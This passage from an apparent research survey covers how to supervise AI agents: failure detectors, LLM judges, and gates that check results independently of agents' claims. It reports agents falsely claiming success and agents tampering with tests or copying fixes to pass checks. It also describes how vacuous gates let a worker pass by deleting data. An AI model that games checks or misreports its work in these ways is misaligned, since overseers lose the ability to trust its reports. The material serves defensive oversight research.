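These results cast doubt on earlier tests of judges that used the rules as ground truth. Lù and colleagues cite one such test on WebArena, in which the best judge agreed with the rule 80.6 percent of the time. The rule may have been wrong in some of the other 19.4 percent. Such a test counts it as an error when a supervisor corrects the rule, as with RF-Agent's teacher. The agents and judges in the expert study are now old, so its exact percentages are a poor guide to current models, but rules are just as rigid when applied to newer models.

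### Simple signals against a trained probe

Some of a detector's skill may come from facts that need no reading at all, such as the length of a run. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, compared several such signals on 660 customer-service runs by the small model Llama-3.1-8B, of which only 64 succeeded. They also read the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes just before each action. For an activation *h* with *d* components, the distance from normal is

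*z* = ‖(*h* − *μ*)/*σ*‖ / √*d*,

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation over the steps of successful runs. A run's score is its largest *z*. The method needs successful runs to define what is normal, but no examples of failure. Asterisks in the table mark results from a different set of 165 runs.

| Signal | AUROC for failure | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
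| Length of transcript | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Keyword for giving up | 0.59* | – | – |
| A tool returned an error | 0.68* | – | – |
| Repeated calls or text | 0.67 | – | – |
| Unusual sequence of tools | 0.62 | – | – |
| Distance of text from successful runs | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Judge, Mistral-Small-24B | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Distance of activations from successful runs | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

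Step count outperforms every text-based signal, so a detector's AUROC of 0.7 may mean only that it has learned to recognise long runs. Length is also unreliable because failing runs are longer in the airline domain but slightly shorter in retail, so a cut-off set in one domain would tend to flag successful runs in the other.

The judge labeled 99 percent of the runs as failures. Because 90 percent had actually failed, its accuracy was between 89 and 91 percent, yet its confidence scores separated successful runs from failed ones no better than chance. The test covered only one small model with one prompt, so it is stronger evidence that accuracy can mislead when most runs fail than that judges in general perform poorly.

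Naagarajan and Streif also trained a probe, a classifier that learns from labelled failures as well as successes, on the activations from the smaller set of runs. It scored 0.79 on runs it hadn't trained on. The distance measure, which uses no failure labels, scored about the same, 0.78, when each successful run was held out. Its higher score of 0.84 isn't quite comparable, because the successful runs being scored had also helped to define normal. The set has only 21 successes, so these results show at most that failure labels didn't help much there.

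Only someone who runs the model can read its activations, so most customers of a commercial model cannot use them. Even with activations, most alerts are false when failures are rare. At a threshold that flags 10 percent of successful runs, 25 percent of the runs flagged by the best combination of signals would be actual failures if one run in 20 failed, and 6 percent would be if one in 100 did.

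### Scoring supervisors by the damage they prevent

All these scores measure whether a supervisor's verdict was right. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) instead measures how much the supervisor improved the outcome of the work. Its agents handle refunds, recalls and stock in a simulated online shop. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, an e-mail or the final call that declares the task finished, a supervisor sees the run so far and may replace the action with another. It can do this only once per run, and it isn't told whether the run will fail.

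The researchers then restore the shop to that moment, carry out the replacement action and let the original agent continue five times. As a control, they do the same with the agent's own action, because agents sometimes recover by chance. In a related test on the failed runs alone, restarting from a random step with no correction led to success 28 percent of the time.

A supervisor's score is the success rate with its intervention minus the rate in the control. The net score also deducts 5 points for each intervention.

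| Supervisor | Failing runs interrupted | Succeeding runs interrupted | Gain on failing runs, in points | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 | 45.5 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 43.5 | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 | 35.5 | 21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 | 32.9 | 19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 30.6 | 18.1 |

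DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol interrupted the same number of failing runs and the same number of succeeding ones, so any score based on those counts would rate them equal. But DeepSeek's interventions rescued considerably more work. Sol tended to step in early and make the agent read a document or an order, but the agent could still repeat its mistake later. The ranking is rough because there were only 87 runs, and only three of the ten differences between pairs of supervisors are statistically clear.

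Agreement with a label is a misleading measure of performance here too. In the test on failed runs, 13 models named the step where each run went wrong and proposed a correction. GPT-6 Astra chose the step favoured by the other models more often than any other model did, but its corrections ranked eighth, though the differences between models are within the margin of error.

The supervisors would probably be worse at spotting failing runs elsewhere, because Canale and Soulis kept only clear cases, in which the agent nearly always failed or nearly always succeeded when restarted. Every failing run also came from three weaker agents, while 18 of the 25 succeeding runs came from a stronger one, so a supervisor could have scored well by interrupting whatever looked like a weak agent's work. The supervisors don't seem to have done this, since they interrupted 8 percent of the weaker agents' successful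 runs and 18 percent of the stronger agent's. Canale and Soulis didn't test a rule or small classifier in the supervisor's place, so we don't know whether one would have done as well.

### Should cheap detectors replace judges?

Advani advises operators to use lightweight detectors to pick out runs for review, and direct checks of the system's state for high-stakes work, rather than rely on judges as the main monitor for false success. Replacing judges with detectors altogether would require showing that judges can't recognise false claims, that detectors can do so on new work, that the saving in time and money matters, and that a detector's verdict is good enough to act on. Advani does not argue for full replacement, and says that the detector is not precise enough to work without human review.

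The evidence supports the claim about judges only for five older models that read transcripts of customer-service conversations. GPT-6 Astra recognised 70 to 81 percent of robot agents' false claims from their final images, and the supervisors in ReplayRCA interrupted nearly every failing run with few false alarms. Those tasks may be easier, and none of these studies tested the newer models on Advani's data, but the older results still don't establish a limit on judges in general.

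Detectors carry over to new tasks and new agents. When Advani left one agent's runs out of the training data, the boosted trees still averaged 0.91 on that agent. Detectors carry over less well to new domains. The linear model needed 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain to improve from 0.69 to between 0.79 and 0.83, and the boosted trees got worse with the same examples. Someone has to label those examples correctly first, so a detector can't fully replace a reliable check.

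Changes in wording can weaken detection even within a domain. Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the endings of 50 honest failures as confident claims of success, and the detector gave only 10 of these false claims a suspicion score above one half. The score for Naagarajan and Streif's text measure fell from 0.81 to 0.55 when a different model played the customer, even with the same agent.

A boosted-tree model takes about 1.2 milliseconds to reach a verdict, and a judge takes about 4 seconds. That difference may determine which one is practical for a supervisor that checks after every action, but it hardly matters if the supervisor checks only once, at the end of a task that took the agent ten minutes.

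Whether a verdict is good enough to act on depends on how often the worker finishes its tasks. In Advani's mix, 93 percent of the runs were finished and 7 percent ended in a false claim. Among runs that the detector doesn't flag at the 10 percent setting, about 98 percent are finished. That clears the 95 percent threshold for an operator who considers a false accept 20 times as bad as a false reject. Among runs that pass the judge's check, the figure would still be about 93 percent, so the judge would be useless to this operator. If only half of all runs were finished, the figure for runs that pass the detector's check would be just 77 percent. The detector's approval meets the 95 percent threshold only when at least 86 percent of all runs are finished, assuming the detector performs as well on new tasks as it did in the triage table.

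Half of the runs that the detector flags are finished, so rejecting them all would send good work back. Flagged runs therefore need a second, more expensive check. Advani's Sonnet judge would add little in that role. Combining its scores with the detector's raised the AUROC only from 0.83 to 0.86, even though the two sets of scores just partly overlapped.

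## Checks that ignore the agent's claim

If a detector flags a reported refund as suspicious, the obvious next step is to look in the payment system. A program can do that without reading a word the agent wrote. Bhardwaj and colleagues build their harness around gates, which check results in this way. In their definition, a gate is independent of the worker if it meets three conditions:

- The gate and the worker are separate objects.
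- The gate does not receive the worker's transcript, so it cannot read the worker's account of what happened.
- The gate's code is among the protected files, which the worker cannot edit.

Many teams put a validation step in the same repository as the work, which meets only the first condition. A single commit can change both the product and its test, and the validator often receives the worker's own summary as input.

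These conditions control who can read and write what, but the gate and the worker can still make the same mistakes. If one model writes both a program and its test, the two may leave out the same case. In companion work by Bhardwaj and colleagues, two copies of one model worked on each job in turn, and in 90 percent of the jobs where at least one copy failed, both did. Both copies were workers, and the second may have inherited errors from the first, so the figure for a worker and its gate could be quite different.

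### Worker, gate and budget

The third part of the design is a budget, which limits the number of attempts and can also limit time and tokens. A run goes as follows:

1. The worker makes an attempt. It may write only to the files it is supposed to produce.
2. If a protected file has changed, the run stops as KILLED.
3. The gate reads the files and returns a verdict.
4. The harness adds the verdict to a permanent log.
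5. If the gate accepts the result, the run ends as DONE. If the gate could not judge it, the run ends as ERROR.
6. Otherwise the worker tries again. The run ends as HALT when the attempts run out or when several in a row make no progress.

The worker can claim that it has finished at any time during the first step, but no later step uses that claim. The run reaches DONE only if the gate approves the work. If the worker always claims success and the gate always rejects the work, the run must therefore end in HALT. This guarantees only that DONE comes from the gate, and a bad gate can still approve unfinished work.

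Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the budget with a limit of ten attempts and a worker that repaired one faulty record per attempt. With eight faulty records, the run ended as DONE after eight attempts. With twelve, it ended as HALT after ten.

### Three verdicts

A gate returns PASS if the required condition holds, REJECT if it does not, and INCAPACITY if the gate could not determine whether it holds. INCAPACITY ends the run because the worker cannot repair a broken gate by trying again.

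Suppose a gate compares the worker's data file with a reference file. If the worker's file is unreadable, the gate should return REJECT and the worker should write the file again. If the reference file is unreadable, the gate should return INCAPACITY. The error message may be identical in both cases, so the verdict depends on who was responsible for the file, which the task's designer recorded before the run by listing the protected files. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore allow INCAPACITY only if the gate was called incorrectly or a protected file is missing or unreadable.

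When a task calls for a result, "there was nothing to check" must therefore count as REJECT. Producing the result was the worker's job, and the gate can report what is wrong so that the worker can act on it. Bhardwaj and colleagues learned this from their own system, where 24 checkers returned INCAPACITY for empty or malformed results. A worker that wrote a broken file lost its run instead of getting a chance to fix the file. The mistake also distorted their tests of the gates, because 84 of 233 trials counted as "not judged" and dropped out of the error rate. The rate looked perfect because the hard cases were missing.

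Some tasks do require something to be absent. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) had agents delete a file from every site of a distributed storage service. Their verifier records the file's identifier beforehand, then confirms that the path is gone and that no site still holds any of the file's data. A failed lookup does not count as absence. If the verifier cannot read enough of the service to decide, it returns NotDetermined, which serves the same purpose as INCAPACITY. An airline's gate would need such a verdict when the payment system does not respond. The rule about protected files does not cover that case.

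The same study had agents copy files between sites, which takes time even after the service accepts the request. The verifier checked for each copy every three seconds for 30 seconds. With no artificial delay, 23 of 56 copies were not in place by the deadline. Some agents had given a site's display name where the service needed an internal identifier, so the service accepted the call and changed nothing. A gate that checks only once, when the agent reports, might reject a copy that would have arrived in time. Checking a refund that takes a day to appear would also require a waiting period.

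### A check that passes when nothing is there

Bhardwaj and colleagues call a gate vacuous if its condition holds when the thing it checks is absent. One of their tasks was to repair a set of accounts, and its gate worked roughly like this:

```
function ledger_gate(transactions):
    if total debits == total credits
       and every transaction has a category:
        return PASS
    return REJECT
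```

Suppose the accounts contain a debit of $100 and a credit of $90. The gate rejects them. The worker then deletes both entries. Debits and credits are now both zero, and no transaction lacks a category, so the gate returns PASS. The worker's instructions forbade deleting entries, but nothing checked whether it obeyed. The repaired gate keeps a list of the original transactions and rejects the accounts if any are missing, so it also catches a worker that deletes only some of them.

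A refund gate could have the same defect. The condition "every refund on this booking has the status 'paid'" is true when the booking has no refunds, so it is met even for the customer whose $686 refund never existed. The gate must first check that a $686 refund exists.

A gate's own search can also leave it with nothing to check. Another gate in the catalogue was meant to catch invented legal citations. It searched the document for citations to any law reporter (a series in which court decisions appear) on a list of known ones, and checked each citation it found. It passed a document citing the invented case *Smith v. Jones, 500 F.3d 100*, because F.3d was not on the list and the search found nothing. Invented citations are probably more likely than real ones to name an unlisted series, and therefore to go unchecked.

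Reviewers easily miss this defect because every condition in the code is a correct requirement, such as debits equaling credits. The code also needs a condition that the transactions exist.

### A check that the worker answers itself

A check can also be strict about a value that the worker supplied. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a check as applying a criterion *Q* to a property *f*(*s*) of its subject *s*. The check is self-attested if *s* can choose the value of *f*(*s*) whatever the truth is. Suppose the airline's agent fills in a form at the end of each case, and the gate reads it:

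```
function refund_gate(form):
    if form.amount_refunded == 686.00:
        return PASS
    return REJECT
```

This gate would reject a refund that was one cent short. It would also accept the missing refund, because the agent writes in the form, either mistakenly or deceptively, that it paid $686. A supervisor that accepts an AppWorld run because its status field contains "success" has the same flaw.

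The gate has to get the amount from a source the worker does not control, such as the payment system's record for that booking. Requiring the form to exist would not help, since nothing is missing.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found three examples in their harness and its tests, and the subject in each was software other than the worker. One rule required every PASS to come with a written reason. The code checked whether the reason was blank by calling a function that belonged to the reason itself, so a gate could satisfy the rule with a blank reason whose function always returned "looks-fine". In another case, a test of the installation program used a fake Python interpreter that always reported success, so the test passed although many real systems refused the installation.

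### Testing gates with broken results

If the author of a gate also thinks up the faulty results for testing it, the test will contain the faults that the author already had in mind. Bhardwaj and colleagues tried to avoid this by breaking good results mechanically:

1. The worker produces a result that the gate accepts.
2. A program damages it with a fixed operation, such as emptying the file or replacing its text with filler.
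3. The program labels the result as broken before the gate sees it.
4. The gate judges it, and a PASS counts as a false accept.

Harmless changes to the same results measure false rejects. An automated test checks that the program that damages the results does not import or read any gate. For 38 further trials, five coding agents saw a task's purpose and its finished result, but not the gate. They wrote changes that met the requirement as worded but defeated its purpose, such as a test file that tested nothing.

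The catalogue had 69 tasks from areas such as law, finance and software, and its gates had passed review. Bhardwaj and colleagues report 47 defective gates, although their breakdown counts defects rather than distinct gates. It lists 20 cases of accepting a broken result, 14 of still accepting one after a partial repair, 11 of recording a rejection as INCAPACITY, and 2 of rejecting good work. They call all 47 vacuous, a term that fits the wrong acceptances much better than the two rejections of good work.

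After the repairs, the gates accepted none of 209 broken results. Bhardwaj and colleagues then left the gates unchanged and damaged results by removing their content but keeping their outline, rather than destroying the whole result as the earlier mechanical operations had. This left forms with blank fields, headings with no text under them, and program functions that did nothing.

| | Defects that had guided the repairs | New family of defects |
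|---|---|---|
| Broken results accepted | 0 of 209 | 14 of 60 (23.3%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 0–1.8% | 14.4–35.4% |
| Good results rejected | 0 of 62 | 0 of 35 |

Ten of the 14 false accepts came from conditions that are true for an empty list, as in the accounts example. Three came from gates for legal documents, which accepted clause headings with nothing beneath them. The developers had already fixed this fault in a gate for operations manuals, but had not looked for it in the three similar gates.

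The first count was 21 false accepts in 67 trials. Bhardwaj and colleagues reviewed all 21 and removed seven in which they thought the gate was right. In one of the seven, the task required that a project's tests contain no fixed waiting times, and empty tests meet that requirement. But a person who asked for this would hardly be happy with empty tests, so a rate somewhat above 23.3 percent is also defensible.

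A quoted false-accept rate therefore applies only to a particular gate and mix of defects. Suppose the gates catch every destroyed result and accept 23.3 percent of the hollowed-out ones. The overall rate is then about 2 percent if one failure in ten is hollowed out, and 21 percent if nine in ten are. The confidence interval of 0 to 1.8 percent accounts for chance variation within the old mix, but doesn't bound the rate for a new one.

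The difference can reverse an operator's decision about whether to rely on a gate. If a worker succeeds 60 percent of the time and the gate never rejects finished work, a false-accept rate of 1.8 percent gives an accepted task a 99 percent chance of being finished. A rate of 23.3 percent reduces that chance to 87 percent, which is too low for an operator who needs 95 percent.

Neither figure predicts how often these gates would accept a real agent's work, which may fail in other ways, for example by applying the wrong tax rate in an otherwise complete payroll. Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested only their own gates, on tasks they had chosen, with defects that they or their chosen agents had produced. To interpret such a rate, a reader needs to know which defects it covers, whether the same defects guided the repairs, and how many trials ended without a verdict. The method also finds only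 defects that show up when the result changes, so it could not have found the self-attested checks in the harness, which two commercial coding agents found when they audited the code.

### Adding a judge to a gate

A supervisor can use a language model judge as well as a gate and accept only if both accept. Let *U* be a fixed set of unfinished results, *G* the ones that the gate accepts, and *J* the ones that the judge accepts. The supervisor accepts only results that are in both *G* and *J*, and all of those are in *G*. So

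|*G* ∩ *J*| / |*U*| ≤ |*G*| / |*U*|,

and the false-accept rate cannot be higher than the gate's own. For finished results, the supervisor rejects everything the gate rejects and possibly more, so the false-reject rate cannot be lower than the gate's.

The proof holds however bad the judge is. Even if the worker persuades the judge to accept everything, the supervisor is no worse than the gate alone. That would not be true if acceptance by either one were enough, because every false accept by the judge would then count. The harness that Bhardwaj and colleagues built therefore allows no rule except requiring both to accept.

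The judge may still do more harm than good. Suppose 60 of 100 tasks are finished. The table uses an invented gate and judge.

| Supervisor | False accepts among 40 unfinished tasks | False rejects among 60 finished tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gate alone | 10 | 2 |
| Judge alone | 12 | 6 |
| Both must accept, independent errors | 3 | 7.8 |
| Both must accept, judge misses everything the gate misses | 10 | 6 to 8 |

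If the errors are independent, adding the judge prevents seven false accepts and causes about six false rejects, which is worthwhile when a false accept does more harm than a false reject. If the judge misses the same failures as the gate, it prevents no false accepts and still causes at least four false rejects.

The proof also covers only one decision on a given result. If the agent can retry after a rejection, the extra false rejects can still lead to more false accepts.

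### Should a claim count for anything?

The loop of worker, gate and budget gives the worker's claim no weight at all. The argument for that has four premises:

1. A worker can report success whether or not it succeeded. The robot agents in RUIBench declared completion in more than 70 percent of their failures.
2. The supervisor does not know how far to discount a report. On tau2-bench, false claims made up 3 percent of failures in the telecom domain and 47 percent in retail.
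3. Reading the report can make the supervisor's judgement worse. In Advani's tests, three judges were less suspicious of failed runs that ended confidently.
4. A check of the result answers the same question directly, so a supervisor that has one does not need the report.

The first premise is well supported. The second holds for a new agent or a new kind of task, but an operator with many labelled runs can measure how reliable the claims are, at least until the model or the work changes. The evidence for the third comes from older language models, and the claim's wording has no effect on a program that gives the claim a fixed weight. The fourth depends on how good the check is, since a perfect check makes the claim redundant, but other evidence can still help if the check accepts a fifth of broken results.

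An agent's claim of success is some evidence that it finished the task. If an agent reports success every time it succeeds and in 36 percent of its failures, as in the tau2-bench data overall, a report of success multiplies the odds that the task is finished by 2.8. Claude Code declared completion in 82 percent of its failures in RUIBench, so the same calculation gives a factor of only 1.2. A supervisor that runs only when the worker says "done" gains even less from the claim, because every case it sees includes one.

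Admissions of failure are more useful than claims of success because they seem far more reliable. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested coding agents that build or improve other agents, and compared their final reports with the records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion. In one of the nine, Qwen3.6 called its research agent validated and said that all citations resolved, one round after a judge had found no matching citations. With only 21 reports admitting failure or partial completion, up to about 13 percent of such admissions could still be wrong.

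A supervisor can use this asymmetry safely by accepting only when the gate passes the result and the worker has not admitted failure. The false-accept rate then cannot rise, for the same reason as with a judge. In the harness of Bhardwaj and colleagues, a worker could truthfully say that it had failed to repair the accounts, and a vacuous gate would still end the run as DONE. The premises therefore support a narrower rule, that a claim of success should never count in favour of acceptance. An admission of failure can count against acceptance, though this causes some false rejects when a worker wrongly believes it has failed. Workers trained under such a rule might also learn to stop admitting failure.

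The worker's account can also help after the verdict. In one experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, a coding agent ran out of attempts on every task while three others succeeded immediately. The gate correctly rejected the agent's work, but the agent was not at fault, because it had been saving its files in a folder that the gate did not read. Its message "Created and verified" gave the location, so discarding such messages would make the fault harder to find. Orzechowski and colleagues use the record of service calls in a similar way. If the agent never made a valid request, their system sends it back with the correct identifier. If the request was valid but the service was slow, the system waits. In both cases, the system accepts the task only after the verifier observes the required state.

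### Tasks without a written test

A gate needs a condition that a program can check, and many requests do not include one. Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that more requirements can be checked this way than people expect. For example, their gate for a measurable objective checks for a numerical target, a unit and a deadline. They set aside four requirements as impossible to check mechanically, but later found a check for each. However, their gate for readable prose requires sentences to average no more than 25 words, so nonsense written in short sentences would pass.

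*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a report by the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models, treats this as a general problem. Every check is a proxy for what the user wants, and users often cannot say what they want until they see a result that lacks it. The team studied substitutes for written tests while training coding agents.

To check a website, a language model plans clicks and other actions, a program carries them out in a real browser, and a judge compares recordings of the page with a checklist. This can reveal a button that does nothing, which screenshots and source code may not. A simpler judge that saw only screenshots and code ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, but agreed with people in only 34 to 41 percent of comparisons between two websites. Ties may account for part of the disagreement, but a supervisor has to judge individual cases correctly,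 so ranking models well is not enough.

Users' replies can also serve as a check. The Qwen team labelled more than 500,000 exchanges between software engineers and a coding assistant. After the opening requests, 20 percent of the users' replies were negative, 3.5 percent were positive, and the rest were neutral. A complaint is therefore fairly clear evidence that the assistant failed, but the lack of one is little evidence that it succeeded. Users also complain only after they have received the work, which is too late to prevent a false accept.

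The hardest case is a complete software project built from a description. Here the team used an evaluator agent that draws up a checklist, inspects the project and runs its own tests. They checked its scores against the results of the original projects' test suites on 104 tasks. The evaluator sometimes judged code without running it, repaired the worker's code before testing it, or made excuses for failures. It also sometimes ran the worker's tests instead of writing new ones, which turned the evaluation into a self-attested check.

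With better instructions, the evaluator picked the best of up to four projects on 67.4 percent of tasks, up from 57.9 percent. An even longer list of prohibitions lowered this to 59.6 percent. The strongest model tested, Claude Opus 4.7, reached 70.4 percent, but the projects it rated as passing averaged only 0.615 out of 1 on the original tests. An operator could use such an evaluator to choose between attempts, but its approval is weak evidence that a project is finished.

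*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for office work on a desktop computer. When the worker says it has finished, a language model checks the saved files and application data. This checker is given the task's instructions but nothing the worker wrote about its progress. It caught a calendar import in which only 8 of 14 events had been saved. Yet it accepted 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it (89 percent), mostly because they contained wrong values and it could not work out the right ones. Ignoring the worker's account protects a checker from being misled by it, but the checker still has to know or work out the right answer.

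### Tests that miss part of the task

A task's written test may be a poor one. *The Verification Horizon* describes coding tasks made from past changes to real projects. Each task's test has to fail on the old code and pass on the corrected code. Such a test can tell those two versions apart but may still miss much of what was requested. The Qwen team found tests that checked features not mentioned in the request, and tests that required a spelling mistake in the output. Faulty tasks were especially common among those their agent never solved, so faulty tests may have caused some of the agent's apparent failures.

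A test of the final code also cannot show how the agent produced it. After training without a monitor, a Qwen model used forbidden shortcuts to pass the tests, such as looking up the original fix or tampering with the tests, in an average of 28.6 percent of runs across three benchmarks. When a monitor checked the agent's actions during training and penalised shortcuts, that share fell to 0.6 percent, and the share of runs that passed without a detected shortcut rose from 40.2 to 60.5 percent. The same monitor both penalised and measured shortcuts, so the model may also have learned shortcuts that the monitor does not recognise.

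Whether a copied fix counts as a false accept depends on the task. A company that only wants the bug gone may be content with a copied fix if the licence allows it. If the rules forbid outside help, the supervisor needs to check the record of actions as well as the result, and it can do both without reading the worker's claim.

Incomplete tests are a good reason to distrust a gate's PASS, but they don't make the worker's claim more credible, because the worker may have overlooked the same thing the tests leave out. In the pull-request case from Yang and colleagues, the changes were on the wrong branch, and neither the passing tests nor the agent's report revealed it. A gate that checked the pull request for the new commit would have found the error.

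The Qwen team argues that no fixed check stays reliable while a model trains against it, because the model learns to exploit the difference between the check and what the user wants. The risk is smaller when an operator runs an agent without training it, but a worker that is told why its last attempt failed can still adjust its work to pass the gate instead of completing the task. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that this makes false accepts more likely with each attempt, but they have not yet measured it. Their broken results came from mechanical damage and single edits, not from workers retrying after a rejection, so even the 23.3 percent figure does not account for this effect.
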